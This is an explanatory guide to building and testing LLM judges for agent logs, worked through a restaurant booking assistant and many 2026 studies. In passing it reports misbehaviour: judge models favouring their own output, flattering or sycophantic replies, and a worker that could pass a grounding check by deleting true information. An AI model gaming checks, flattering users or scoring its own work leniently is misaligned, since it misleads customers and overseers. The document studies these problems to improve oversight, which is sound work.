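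Whole logs appear to be harder to judge than single claims. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered real agent logs so that the agent invented a premise, passed a wrong argument or misread a tool result. Fourteen models had to separate the altered logs from an equal number of sound ones. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Most models were close to 50% in Chinese. Newer models may do better, and natural faults may be easier or harder to spot than inserted ones. Still, a judge will probably do better with one claim and the relevant log lines than with a whole log and a general question about it.

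Average scores can hide disagreement about individual messages. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a university's policy assistant for groundedness from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 had the same retrieved text as the assistant. Its average score was 1.667 and the human raters' was 1.632, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.40.

In a revision loop, a false alarm can waste time and also remove true information from the message. If the judge wrongly rejects "you can cancel free until 24 hours before", the easiest way for the worker to pass the next check is to delete the sentence. The new message passes on grounding, but Dana no longer knows the cancellation limit. The feedback should therefore name the log line that appears to contradict the claim, or state that the judge found none, and tell the worker to check the policy before removing anything.

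## Judging tone

The judge can cite the booking call to support its confirmation verdict on Dana's run, and the retrieved policy to support its grounding verdict. For tone, it can cite only line 5. Two managers could disagree about whether that message was warm enough for Dana or too familiar, and no other line in the log would resolve the disagreement.

When one manager would pass a message and another would fail it, the judge can agree with only one of them, so disagreement between managers also limits how closely any judge can match them. A judge's agreement with people therefore means little unless we know how often those people agree with one another.

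### How well people and judges agree

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, measured how closely raters agree when judging empathy. They used 200 text conversations in which one person shares a personal problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated the replies on 21 questions. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts close but not identical ratings as partial agreement.

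The median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the last figure, but the kappas for the separate questions have a median of 0.33.) Gemini's ratings were compared with the median of all three experts' ratings, which is more stable than any one expert's, so its slightly higher kappa doesn't show that it outperformed the experts.

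The medians also don't show that Gemini agreed least with the experts on a question that matters to a restaurant, whether a reply dismissed the other person's emotions. The experts' median kappa was 0.49, but Gemini's kappa with them was only 0.17, a rough figure because the question covered just 50 conversations. Crowdworkers did no better. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, and the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or demonstrated understanding.

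*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) gives figures for respectful tone. The average of three people's ratings had a reliability of 0.675, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.537 with that average. If the people's errors are random, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about √0.675, or 0.82. The noise in the human ratings therefore explains some of GPT-4o's shortfall, but not most of it. A single rater is noisier still:

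0.675 / (3 − 2 × 0.675) ≈ 0.41

One manager's labels are thus a poor standard for testing a tone judge, and a company should have several people label the same messages.

Sometimes the judge lacks information that the human labellers had. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes a judge that classifies how politely players speak in a game of hidden roles. It reached a kappa of 0.88 on 43 rewritten messages, but these included only messages on which both researchers had agreed. On 135 pieces of feedback from another study, kappa was 0.59. The judge recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 veiled criticisms. The people who labelled that feedback knew the speaker's real opinion, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a criticism. A judge that reads a restaurant's log doesn't have a sarcastic customer's real opinion to compare with the words.

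Judges can also score too high. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared scores from three trained annotators, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, all using the same rubric on 242 retail and telecom conversations. For user experience, the models' average scores were 1.8 to 2.3 times those of the first annotator. Disagreement among the annotators doesn't explain the gap, since their averages on telecom conversations differed by at most 0.037, on scores of around 0.2. User experience covers more than tone, though, and averages can't show whether the models ranked the conversations correctly.

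It is also unclear whose opinion a tone judge should match. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six questions, crowdworkers matched those ratings better than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that both groups may simply have rated everything too high. A restaurant wants its customers to feel well treated, so it has a reason to use their ratings, but customers also give flattery high ratings.

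### Four checks instead of "professional and empathetic"

Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed most on what they could see in the text. Their median kappa was 0.69 on whether the supporter asked questions that encouraged the other person to say more, and the same on whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice. It was 0.43 on whether the supporter demonstrated understanding. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar pattern among judge models, whose scores agreed more consistently on explicit signals, such as a refusal.

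Scoring the same quality under several names doesn't help. One of the rating schemes asked separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, and the experts' answers overlapped so much that most of the questions were redundant. A rubric that lists "warm", "caring" and "empathetic" as three criteria would probably have the same problem.

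The restaurant's tone criterion is that the message suits the customer and the occasion. These four checks are easier to apply:

| Check | Applies when | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The customer reports a problem | The worker asks for information before mentioning the problem |
| No blame | The customer reports a problem or misses a deadline | The worker tells the customer off, or suggests without evidence that the customer caused the problem |
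| Plain bad news | The worker has to refuse something | The customer could read the refusal as a maybe |
| Length | The worker writes to the customer | The message has more than four sentences, not counting booking details and terms |

Suppose Dana writes: "We got there at 7:30 on Friday and you'd given our table away. It was my mum's birthday. I want the deposit back." Only the manager can refund deposits. Here are three possible replies:

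| Reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry we gave your table away, and on your mum's birthday. I can't refund the deposit myself, because only the manager can do that. What name was the booking under?" | Pass | It mentions the problem first, refuses plainly and doesn't blame Dana. |
| "We hold tables for 15 minutes, so please arrive on time in future. Send us your booking name and we'll see what we can do about the deposit." | Fail | It blames Dana, who said she was on time, and never acknowledges the problem. "We'll see what we can do" hides the refusal. |
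| "Sorry about the mix-up with your table. I can't refund the deposit myself, but the manager can. What name was the booking under?" | Borderline: pass | "Mix-up" plays the problem down and the reply ignores the birthday, but it acknowledges the problem before asking for a name. |

Some managers would fail the third reply. If the restaurant wants its worker to mention the birthday, it should add that to the acknowledgement check. Otherwise the standard of warmth will vary with the judge model.

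EVA-Bench, the test of voice agents, defines a similarly vague quality, conciseness, in concrete terms. A caller can't skim or reread a spoken answer, so Bogavelli and colleagues set a typical length of two to four sentences per turn and listed four faults: filler, too many facts at once, long lists read out in full, and more detail than the situation needs. The judge rates each turn from 1 to 3 and labels any fault it finds. It agreed with human linguists about as well as they agreed with one another.

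The prompt also exempts necessary detail, such as a code the agent spells out or a short recap at the end of the call. The restaurant needs a similar exemption, because otherwise the easiest way for its worker to shorten a message would be to leave out the deposit.

A conversation passes on conciseness if its turns average a score of at least 2, so good turns can make up for a bad one. Bogavelli and colleagues chose this lenient threshold because wordiness does no material harm, and fewer than 1% of conversations fell below it. The check for blame should instead fail the conversation if even one message insults Dana.

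### Length, flattery and language

Early judge models were known for preferring longer answers, but newer evidence is mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, using only one rubric, and found that the correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, each of the five chose it at least 88% of the time.

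Friendliness may affect a judge's choice more than length does. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), judges chose the friendlier of two answers 64.3% of the time and the wordier one 58.7% of the time. The preference for friendlier answers isn't necessarily a bias, since those answers may have been better in other ways.

A company can test whether its judge favors compliments or longer replies by adding a compliment and two sentences of filler to replies that failed a check, then running the judge again. None of them should now pass. Ordinary code can count sentences, so the length check barely needs a judge model.

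People like flattery too, so customer ratings are a risky standard for tone. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a flattering model's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant designed to be objective was more accurate than the other versions under pressure from users, but they found it less respectful and less satisfying.

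Validating the user seems to help only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people rate replies with five increasing levels of validation. Trust and perceived competence rose at first and then fell. Language models ranked the levels in the same order as people did, but their scores were calibrated differently, so a cutoff chosen from human ratings may not work for a judge model.

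An empathy criterion can reward flattery by accident, because people tend to see the two together, as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found. The restaurant's rubric should therefore require the worker to acknowledge the problem, not to agree with the customer. If Dana cancels two hours before dinner and insists that she gave a day's notice, the worker can say it is sorry her plans fell through without accepting her account. Repeatedly revising a reply to make it warmer could increase the flattery. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models were also more sycophantic, although it changed the models through training, not feedback on drafts.

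Judges are also less dependable in some languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges choose between two answers in the same language, and found that they did consistently better in European languages than in African ones, particularly on subjects related to culture. Tone depends heavily on culture. For dialects, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to score each reply alone instead of asking which of two is more professional. A restaurant that serves customers in several languages should have fluent speakers label some replies in each and should report the judge's false alarms by language, because a single overall figure could look fine even if the judge fails every informal reply in one language.

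### The halo effect

Line 5 of Dana's log is warm but contains a false promise. A judge that scores everything at once may score the promise too leniently because the tone is warm, or mark down the tone because the promise is false. Psychologists call it the halo effect when a general impression influences ratings of qualities that raters should assess separately.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect in judge models that scored student essays for five skills. Good writers tend to do well on several skills at once, so some correlation between the scores is legitimate. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to account for the essay's quality and the judge's severity, and treated the remaining correlation as halo. Scoring each skill in a separate call cut the median halo across six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and reduced halo for five of the six. People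 show the effect too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges were worse than trained human raters.

Reducing the halo effect doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models on nine sets of texts that people had rated, including chatbot conversations. Their main conclusions were the same whether the LLM judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. They also note that judging each criterion in a separate call raises the cost by much less than the number of calls suggests.

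For the restaurant, one extra call to judge tone is an easy precaution. It should include the conversation and the tone checks, but not the tool results or the other verdicts. The judge then can't mark the message down for a false promise, because it has no policy to check the promise against. Warmth can still influence the grounding verdict if the grounding call includes the whole message. Splitting the message into claims first removes most of the warmth, since "free cancellation at any time" is the same claim however kindly the worker phrases it.

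### Live gate or running average

Most tone checks don't belong in a live gate. A slightly stiff reply does Dana little harm, and people may not agree that it is stiff, so preventing it isn't worth delaying the reply. Asking a second judge to confirm each fail may not help much, because judges can agree with one another more than they agree with people. Rao and Callison-Burch compared four judges on whole chatbot conversations and found a mean weighted kappa of 0.61 between judges, but only 0.35 between the judges and the human ratings.

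A gate makes more sense for serious, recognisable faults in messages that customers don't expect instantly. The restaurant could check replies to complaints and notices that it has cancelled a table, and hold back any that blame or mock the customer. The other tone checks can run afterwards on a sample of logs.

Tone scores are more reliable when averaged over many messages, because some of the errors on single messages cancel out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and judge ratings of 300 responses. For how guarded a response was, the correlation between the two rose from 0.60 on single responses to 0.78 when ratings were averaged for each model. For deference, the correlation on single responses was only 0.14, which is far too low for a gate that passes or blocks single messages.

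If the restaurant's judge is as generous as those that Singh and colleagues tested, its average score will be too high every week, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. The manager can still use the score to compare weeks or versions of the worker, provided the judge stays the same. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. A restaurant that made a similar switch might wrongly conclude that its worker had become ruder, so it should first run both judges on the same old logs.

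The weekly pass rate will hardly change if the agent insults one customer in a thousand, so somebody should read every reply that fails the check for blaming the customer.

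## Choosing and running the judge model

The same rubric can produce different verdicts depending on which model applies it, how many criteria go into each call and how many times the judge votes. Peng and colleagues tested all three choices on RuVerBench, their set of 2,458 human-labelled cases. It contains 1,615 cases about research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 about logs from coding agents, which average 49,400.

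The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, for six of the 18 judges and for the two groups of people who labelled the data.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs | Tool use in coding logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 72.1 |
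| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 | 74.0 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 | – |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 | – |

Peng and colleagues average the two groups' scores to get a human reference of 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding logs. The best judges score close to these averages, but on coding logs the hired annotators beat every judge by more than five points. Both human scores are slightly inflated, because any label on which the two groups agreed became the correct answer.

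A judge that does well on reports may do badly on logs. Qwen3.5-9B is less than 7 points behind the best judge on reports but almost 18 behind on coding logs. The tool-use criteria are the closest to a restaurant's checks on bookings, but there are only about 90 of them. Since the agents satisfied 83% of all the coding criteria, they perhaps failed only 16 of those 90, so the scores in the last column are rough.

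RuVerBench has no customer-service logs. It also leaves out criteria that require subjective judgment, so it doesn't measure how well these models judge tone. Peng and colleagues ran their tests in spring 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can use the ranking to choose three or four candidates, but it still needs to test them on its own logs.

### Partial evidence and invented requirements

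Peng and colleagues read the judges' wrong verdicts and found two main types of error. One is accepting partial evidence. For example, one criterion required a coding agent to combine similar tests into a single test that runs on several inputs. The agent did this for some tests and left others repetitive, but GPT-5.4 marked the criterion as met.

In the second, the judge adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion. One research report met a criterion by describing GitHub's filters for suggestions that match public code. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, failed the report because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary measure.

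Both mistakes could easily happen with Dana's booking. A judge that accepts partial evidence would pass a run in which Dana agreed to 19:30 without hearing about the deposit. A judge that adds requirements would reject "the later one, please" as confirmation because it doesn't contain the word "yes".

Some errors fit neither type. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as the judge, passed an English reply because the user had written in English. It applied a common convention instead of the written rule. A restaurant with an unusual rule, such as quoting the deposit even to regulars who know it, should give the judge a borderline example that shows the rule still applies.

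A judge's strictness also depends on what it is scoring. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as mandatory, while Claude Opus 4.7 was more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, it was the other way round.

### What to send the judge

For coding logs, Peng and colleagues sent the judge the whole log, one criterion and the definitions of the agent's tools. In the prompt, they told the judge to examine the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls, and to answer "success" or "fail" with a short reason.

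The people who labelled the same logs had rules that the judges' prompt didn't include. For example, they were told that a plan to do something doesn't show that the agent did it, and that they should check both the tool call and its result. Part of the gap between judges and people may therefore come from the instructions. A company can easily add these rules to its own prompt.

The prompt also needs two changes before a restaurant could use it. It directs the judge to the agent's side of the log, but Dana's yes is in a customer message and the deposit is in a tool result. It has no "not applicable" verdict, and adding one might prevent some of GPT-5.4's errors, since it often failed agents on conditions that never came up.

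For Dana's booking, the judge should get the worker's instructions, a list of its tools, the log with each line numbered and labeled by source, and the criterion with its borderline example. It doesn't need the criterion's weight or the verdicts on other criteria.

A general instruction to be strict is risky. Peng and colleagues tested six judge models on a fifth of the benchmark, telling them to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. On coding logs, the instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An instruction to accept equivalent wording lowered the coding scores of five of the six models by 2.5 to 8.1 points.

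Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. Kimi K2.6 doesn't fit that explanation well, because it was the strongest of the six on coding logs yet had the second-largest change under the strict prompt. The sample was also small, at about 170 coding criteria. If failures were as common among them as in the full set, about 29 were failures, and in the smaller categories a single changed verdict could move a model's score by three or four points.

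Strictness is therefore better set separately for each criterion. A general instruction such as "Fail anything implicit" might catch a missing deposit, but it would also reject "the later one, please" as confirmation and fail a fair paraphrase of the cancellation policy.

### How many criteria per call

Sending several criteria in one call saves money because the judge processes the log only once. On research reports, this made little difference to accuracy. The six models' scores changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points when each call contained four criteria instead of one.

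On coding logs, every model scored lower when it judged four or five criteria in one call, often by more than ten points. With four criteria, Seed 2.0 Pro lost 15.7 points and Kimi K2.6 lost 31.3. A drop of 31.3 points would bring Kimi's full-benchmark score of 84.3 almost down to the level of guessing. Even with two criteria, Kimi lost 20.0 points, while Seed lost only 1.9.

Some of this loss may come from badly formatted answers. A judge given several criteria has to return a list with the right identifier for each verdict, and Peng and colleagues replaced any answer their software couldn't read with a random label. A company can instead detect an unreadable answer and repeat the call.

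*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge call for each criterion. It tests agents on 184 personal-assistant tasks, such as paying a friend back, on a simulated computer. There are 1,191 criteria, and for each one the judge gets the task, the criterion, all the agent's actions and every screenshot in order. The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model cheap enough to call more than a thousand times per tested agent.

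Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, ended up with the opposite arrangement. Their agents also use a computer, and each task has an average of 9.2 subgoals that the agent must reach in order. The judge decides at every step which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step advances or completes it. They tried three designs:

1. A separate call for every pair of step and subgoal. With an average of 55 steps, that is about 500 calls per task before any follow-up questions. The calls can run at the same time, but each one ignores the order of the subgoals.
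2. One call per step, with a record of the subgoals the agent had worked on so far. This needs far fewer calls, but each has to wait for the one before, so it is slow.
3. One call containing the whole log and all the subgoals.

They chose the third because the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier calls. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly identified whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for independent human reviewers. It was much worse at recognising whether a subgoal was feasible, with a macro-F1 of 61.9, compared with 91.6 for people.

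This result seems to contradict RuVerBench, where putting several criteria in one call did so much harm. The models may explain part of the difference, since Peng and colleagues included no leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in that test. The tasks also differ, because Wang and colleagues' judge answers for each step and so has to work through the log in order, whereas a judge with ten unrelated criteria has to search the same log for ten different things. Wang and colleagues also don't compare the accuracy of their three designs, so separate calls might have done better still.

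Some requests in the third design contained hundreds of screenshots and came to about 500 megabytes. Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted them, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors. A text log is much smaller, and most booking conversations should fit into one call. If a log is too long, the company should remove routine tool output before it removes any customer message, write action or policy, because the judge can't confirm that a customer said yes if that message is missing from its copy.

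A restaurant should start with one call to the judge model for each must-pass criterion. It can try combining the tone checks into one call, since they apply to short messages and no single tone check decides whether the run passes.

### Repeated votes

A judge model can give different verdicts when it reads the same log twice. The simplest remedy is to run it an odd number of times and take the majority verdict. If each vote is correct with probability p, and the votes are independent, then the majority of three is correct with probability

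p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Voting raises the judge's accuracy from 80% to about 90% on a criterion it usually gets right, but lowers it from 30% to about 22% on one it usually gets wrong, because voting also makes the judge's usual mistakes more consistent.

On coding logs, using three votes instead of one raised the six models' scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Five votes changed them by −0.1 to +4.3 points, and further votes added little. On research reports, the gain was at most 1.2 points. GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower on coding logs with nine votes than with one. The majority of its nine votes was wrong on 19.8% of the criteria, and on those a single vote was still right 10.5% of the time.

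Three votes from the judge are worth trying on confirmation, where a wrong verdict has serious consequences. If all three are wrong in the same way, the criterion probably needs a borderline example. If the votes split, the software can send the log to a person.

### What it costs

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the log is as long as RuVerBench's average coding log. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table counts only the log, without the rubric, the instructions or the judge's output.

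| Arrangement | Input tokens | Cost of the log |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all ten criteria | 49,400 | $0.40 |
| Ten calls with one criterion each | 494,000 | $3.95 |
| Ten calls, three votes each | 1,482,000 | $11.86 |

Most booking conversations are far shorter. With a 3,000-token log and the restaurant's seven criteria, one call per criterion uses 21,000 input tokens, or about $0.17. Ordinary code can reduce the total by skipping criteria that don't apply, such as the check on retries when none of the agent's calls failed.

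Caching reduces the cost of repeated calls. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when another call begins with the same text. If stored text costs a fraction c of the normal price, ten calls cost 1 + 9c times as much as one. With c = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, ten calls would cost $0.75 instead of $3.95, and thirty would cost $1.54 instead of $11.86. This works only if the log comes before the criterion in the prompt, as in Peng and colleagues' coding prompt, and the calls run before the provider deletes the stored text.

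A smaller judge can save even more. Wang and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-5.6 on 305 tasks, without caching. Each log was about 145,000 input tokens long. The table shows the results at the highest reasoning setting.

| Judge | Cost per task | Subgoal completion judged correctly | Macro-F1 on whether a step made progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.82 | 94.1% | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.51 | 93.9% | 69.2 |
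| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.05 | 91.2% | 52.8 |
| Human reviewers | – | 95.6% | 94.1 |

Luna cost one-sixteenth as much as Sol and was only about three points worse at recognising completed subgoals. The gap was much wider when they judged whether a step had made progress, which is less clear-cut. A company could use a small judge to check that the booking details match and a larger one to decide whether "go on then" counts as agreeing to a deposit.

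Turning down the judge's reasoning is a poor way to save money on long logs. Without reasoning, Sol's accuracy on completed subgoals fell from 94.1% to 83.8%, but its total cost fell only from $250 to $189, because most of the cost comes from reading the log.

### Panels of different models

Repeated votes from one model can't correct a mistake it makes every time, but a different model might not make that mistake. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs.

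These figures make the judges look more independent than they are. Suppose the overlap is the number of errors two judges share, divided by the number that either makes. If each judge is wrong on a share p of the cases and their errors are unrelated, the expected overlap is

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

Each of the three judges was wrong on roughly 7% of the report criteria. If their errors were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 3.6%, but the actual overlap is more than four times that. With these rates, a majority of three would be wrong on between 2% and 6% of the criteria, depending on how often all three make the same mistake. That is better than 7% for one judge, but worse than the 1.4% that unrelated errors would give.

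*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also finds that models share many of their errors. The 2026 study had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task similar to checking grounding. Together, the nine were only about as informative as two or three independent judges, and adding more than five made almost no difference. The items were short and each was labeled by 100 people, so the exact number may not apply to agents' logs.

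In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) combined judges from five model families and found that the majority verdict was at least as accurate as any single judge. Most of the benefit came from including accurate judges, and less from mixing families.

For the restaurant, asking three similarly good models once each is probably better than asking one model three times, though nobody has compared the two on booking logs. The three models can't share a cache, because each provider has to process the log separately. Two judges may be enough if the software accepts the verdicts they agree on and sends the rest to a person.

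### Can the judge share the worker's model?

A company may want to use its worker's model as the judge too. The main concern is self-preference, the tendency of a judge to score its own output too generously. Pombal and colleagues cite studies from 2025 that found self-preference in judges that compared two answers or gave a numerical score. They tested whether it persists when the judge answers yes or no on each criterion.

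They looked at failed criteria and counted how often the judge wrongly passed them:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share for unrelated models)

If a judge passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

One test used programming problems, where running the code settled whether it met each criterion. Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio overstates the problem, because it judged 97% of the criteria correctly overall and so passed very few of the other models' failures. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two judges had ratios clearly above 1.

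The ratio also can't separate favouritism from a shared blind spot. If GPT-5 overlooked a bug while writing code, it may overlook the same bug while judging that code. Either way, the result for a company is the same. A worker that books after an ambiguous "sure" probably read it as a yes, and a judge running on the same model may well read it that way too.

The bias can matter more for subjective criteria. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points out of 100, and criteria about communication were more prone to the bias than those about accuracy. But some judges scored their own output more harshly, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which had a ratio of 0.71. The correct answers in this test came from a majority of five judge models, so these figures are less certain than those for code.

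Hiding the worker's identity from the judge doesn't do much to reduce bias toward the judge's own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%. Removing the rubric didn't weaken it.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

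Wang and colleagues were less worried about self-preference in their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it scored four Claude models above itself. That result is reassuring but doesn't rule out self-preference, since Sol might have scored itself even lower without that bias. Only human labels on Sol's own runs could settle the question.

A judge from a different model family than the worker's is the safer default if it is about as accurate. If the worker's own model misses 10% of unconfirmed bookings and the best outside judge misses 20%, the restaurant should use the worker's model. Adding outside judges would reduce the bias, as Pombal and colleagues found with a panel of five families, but some bias remained.

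An outside judge is most useful in a revision loop, because any fault that both the worker and the judge miss reaches the customer. It is also useful when a company compares two possible workers, because a bias of 4 points could decide which one it picks.

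## Testing the judge against people and reading its scores

Testing a judge on a company's own logs takes six steps:

1. Collect logs with enough real faults for each must-pass criterion, plus a random sample of ordinary logs.
2. Have two people label each log independently, with the same rubric as the judge and without seeing its verdicts.
3. Measure how well the two people agree, then have them settle their disagreements.
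4. Use part of the labelled logs to revise the rubric and the prompt, and hold back the rest.
5. Run the judge on the held-back logs and report its misses and false alarms for each criterion.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the judge model, the rubric or the worker.

### Collecting enough faults

If 2% of the worker's runs contain an unconfirmed booking, a random sample of 500 logs would include about ten of them. If the judge caught nine of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would be 60% to 98%. Catching 45 out of 50 unconfirmed bookings would narrow the interval to 79% to 96%.

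Finding 50 faults by random sampling would mean reading about 2,500 logs, so a targeted search is better. It can start with complaints and refund requests, and code can pick out bookings that didn't follow a customer message. The search shouldn't rely on logs that the judge has already failed, because they include none of the faults it missed and would make it appear to catch everything.

The random sample gives the best measure of false alarms. Logs found by searching for suspicious behavior are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so using them would make the false-alarm rate look too high.

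Adding faults to the test set also raises kappa. Take a judge that is right about 90% of faulty runs and 90% of sound ones. If half the test logs are faulty, its kappa is 0.80. On live logs, where 2% are faulty, chance agreement is much higher:

pₑ = 0.02 × 0.116 + 0.98 × 0.884 ≈ 0.869

κ = (0.90 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.869) ≈ 0.24

The judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes a similar warning about its own figures. People rated responses chosen to cover the full range of the judges' scores, which makes agreement look better than it would on a random sample. The rates of misses and false alarms, reported separately, don't depend on the mix of logs in this way.

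### Labelling the logs

People who see the judge's verdict first may be more likely to agree with it. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, annotators read the judge's evidence before labelling each criterion. The judge agreed with them slightly more often than they agreed with one another (82.6% compared with 79.3%), but we can't tell how much of that agreement came from showing them the evidence.

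Labelling a few practice logs helps the two people interpret the rubric the same way, and discussing their disagreements helps further. For *ConDABench* (2025), three data-analysis experts rated simulated conversations with a data-analysis tool from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 at first. After they discussed their disagreements, the correlation rose to 0.79 on another batch of similar size. Whatever two labellers agree on in such a discussion should go into the judge's rubric.

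Some logs will remain ambiguous, and how a test counts them affects the result. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 between its judge and a human rater, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreeing with the judge. It's better to list these cases separately, or to have the manager decide them before anyone looks at the judge's verdict.

The held-back logs matter because a rubric revised to fix particular mistakes will do well on the logs where those mistakes appeared. Once the company has used a held-back log to change the rubric, it needs to replace that log with a new one.

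### Three published tests

Bogavelli and colleagues tested the judges in EVA-Bench, their benchmark for voice agents, on 63 held-out samples per measure, labelled by two linguists. On faithfulness, which includes following policy, the judge's kappa with the linguists was 0.836, compared with 0.740 between the two linguists.

The confidence intervals for the judge (0.729 to 0.915) and the linguists (0.566 to 0.870) overlap widely, so this result doesn't show that the judge is better than a linguist. The linguists also saw the judge's output before labelling, except when they rated how accurately the agent spoke. On that measure the judge still matched them, with a kappa of 0.777 compared with 0.754 between the two linguists.

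Agreement varied more when Bogavelli and colleagues reduced the scores to pass or fail. The judge's kappa was 0.860 on faithfulness but 0.664 on whether the agent kept the conversation moving. The linguists' kappa with each other on that second measure was only 0.553.

Bogavelli and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores came from the judge giving different scores to the same conversation. It was between 5.5% and 37.5%, depending on the measure and the agent. Differences between repeated attempts at the same task accounted for more, between 40.4% and 80.4%. They conclude that the scores reflect the agents' behaviour and not measurement noise. But this analysis can only detect inconsistency, so it would not reveal a judge that passed every unconfirmed booking.

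*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested a judge that scores each turn of an agent's work on four qualities, such as whether the agent checked its results. Three professionals, with backgrounds in software, data analysis and compliance, each scored 50 turns sampled from 25 tasks, after practising on five others. Across the 200 pairs of scores, the judge's agreement with the people's average was 0.851 (kappa), and 87% of the disagreements were within one level of the scale.

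The kappa between the people was 0.874, and Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the judge performs about as well as one person. The comparison slightly favours the judge because they measured it against the average of all three people. They also report 0.874 for the experts who wrote the first rubrics, so it isn't entirely clear which group the figure describes.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tests which of two conflicting values an agent's actions favour, had the most careful labelling of the three. Three psychologists scored 100 runs, giving each criterion a 0, 1 or 2, without knowing which model had produced the runs or what the judge had decided. The judge gave exactly the same score as the psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 items, though this figure isn't corrected for chance agreement.

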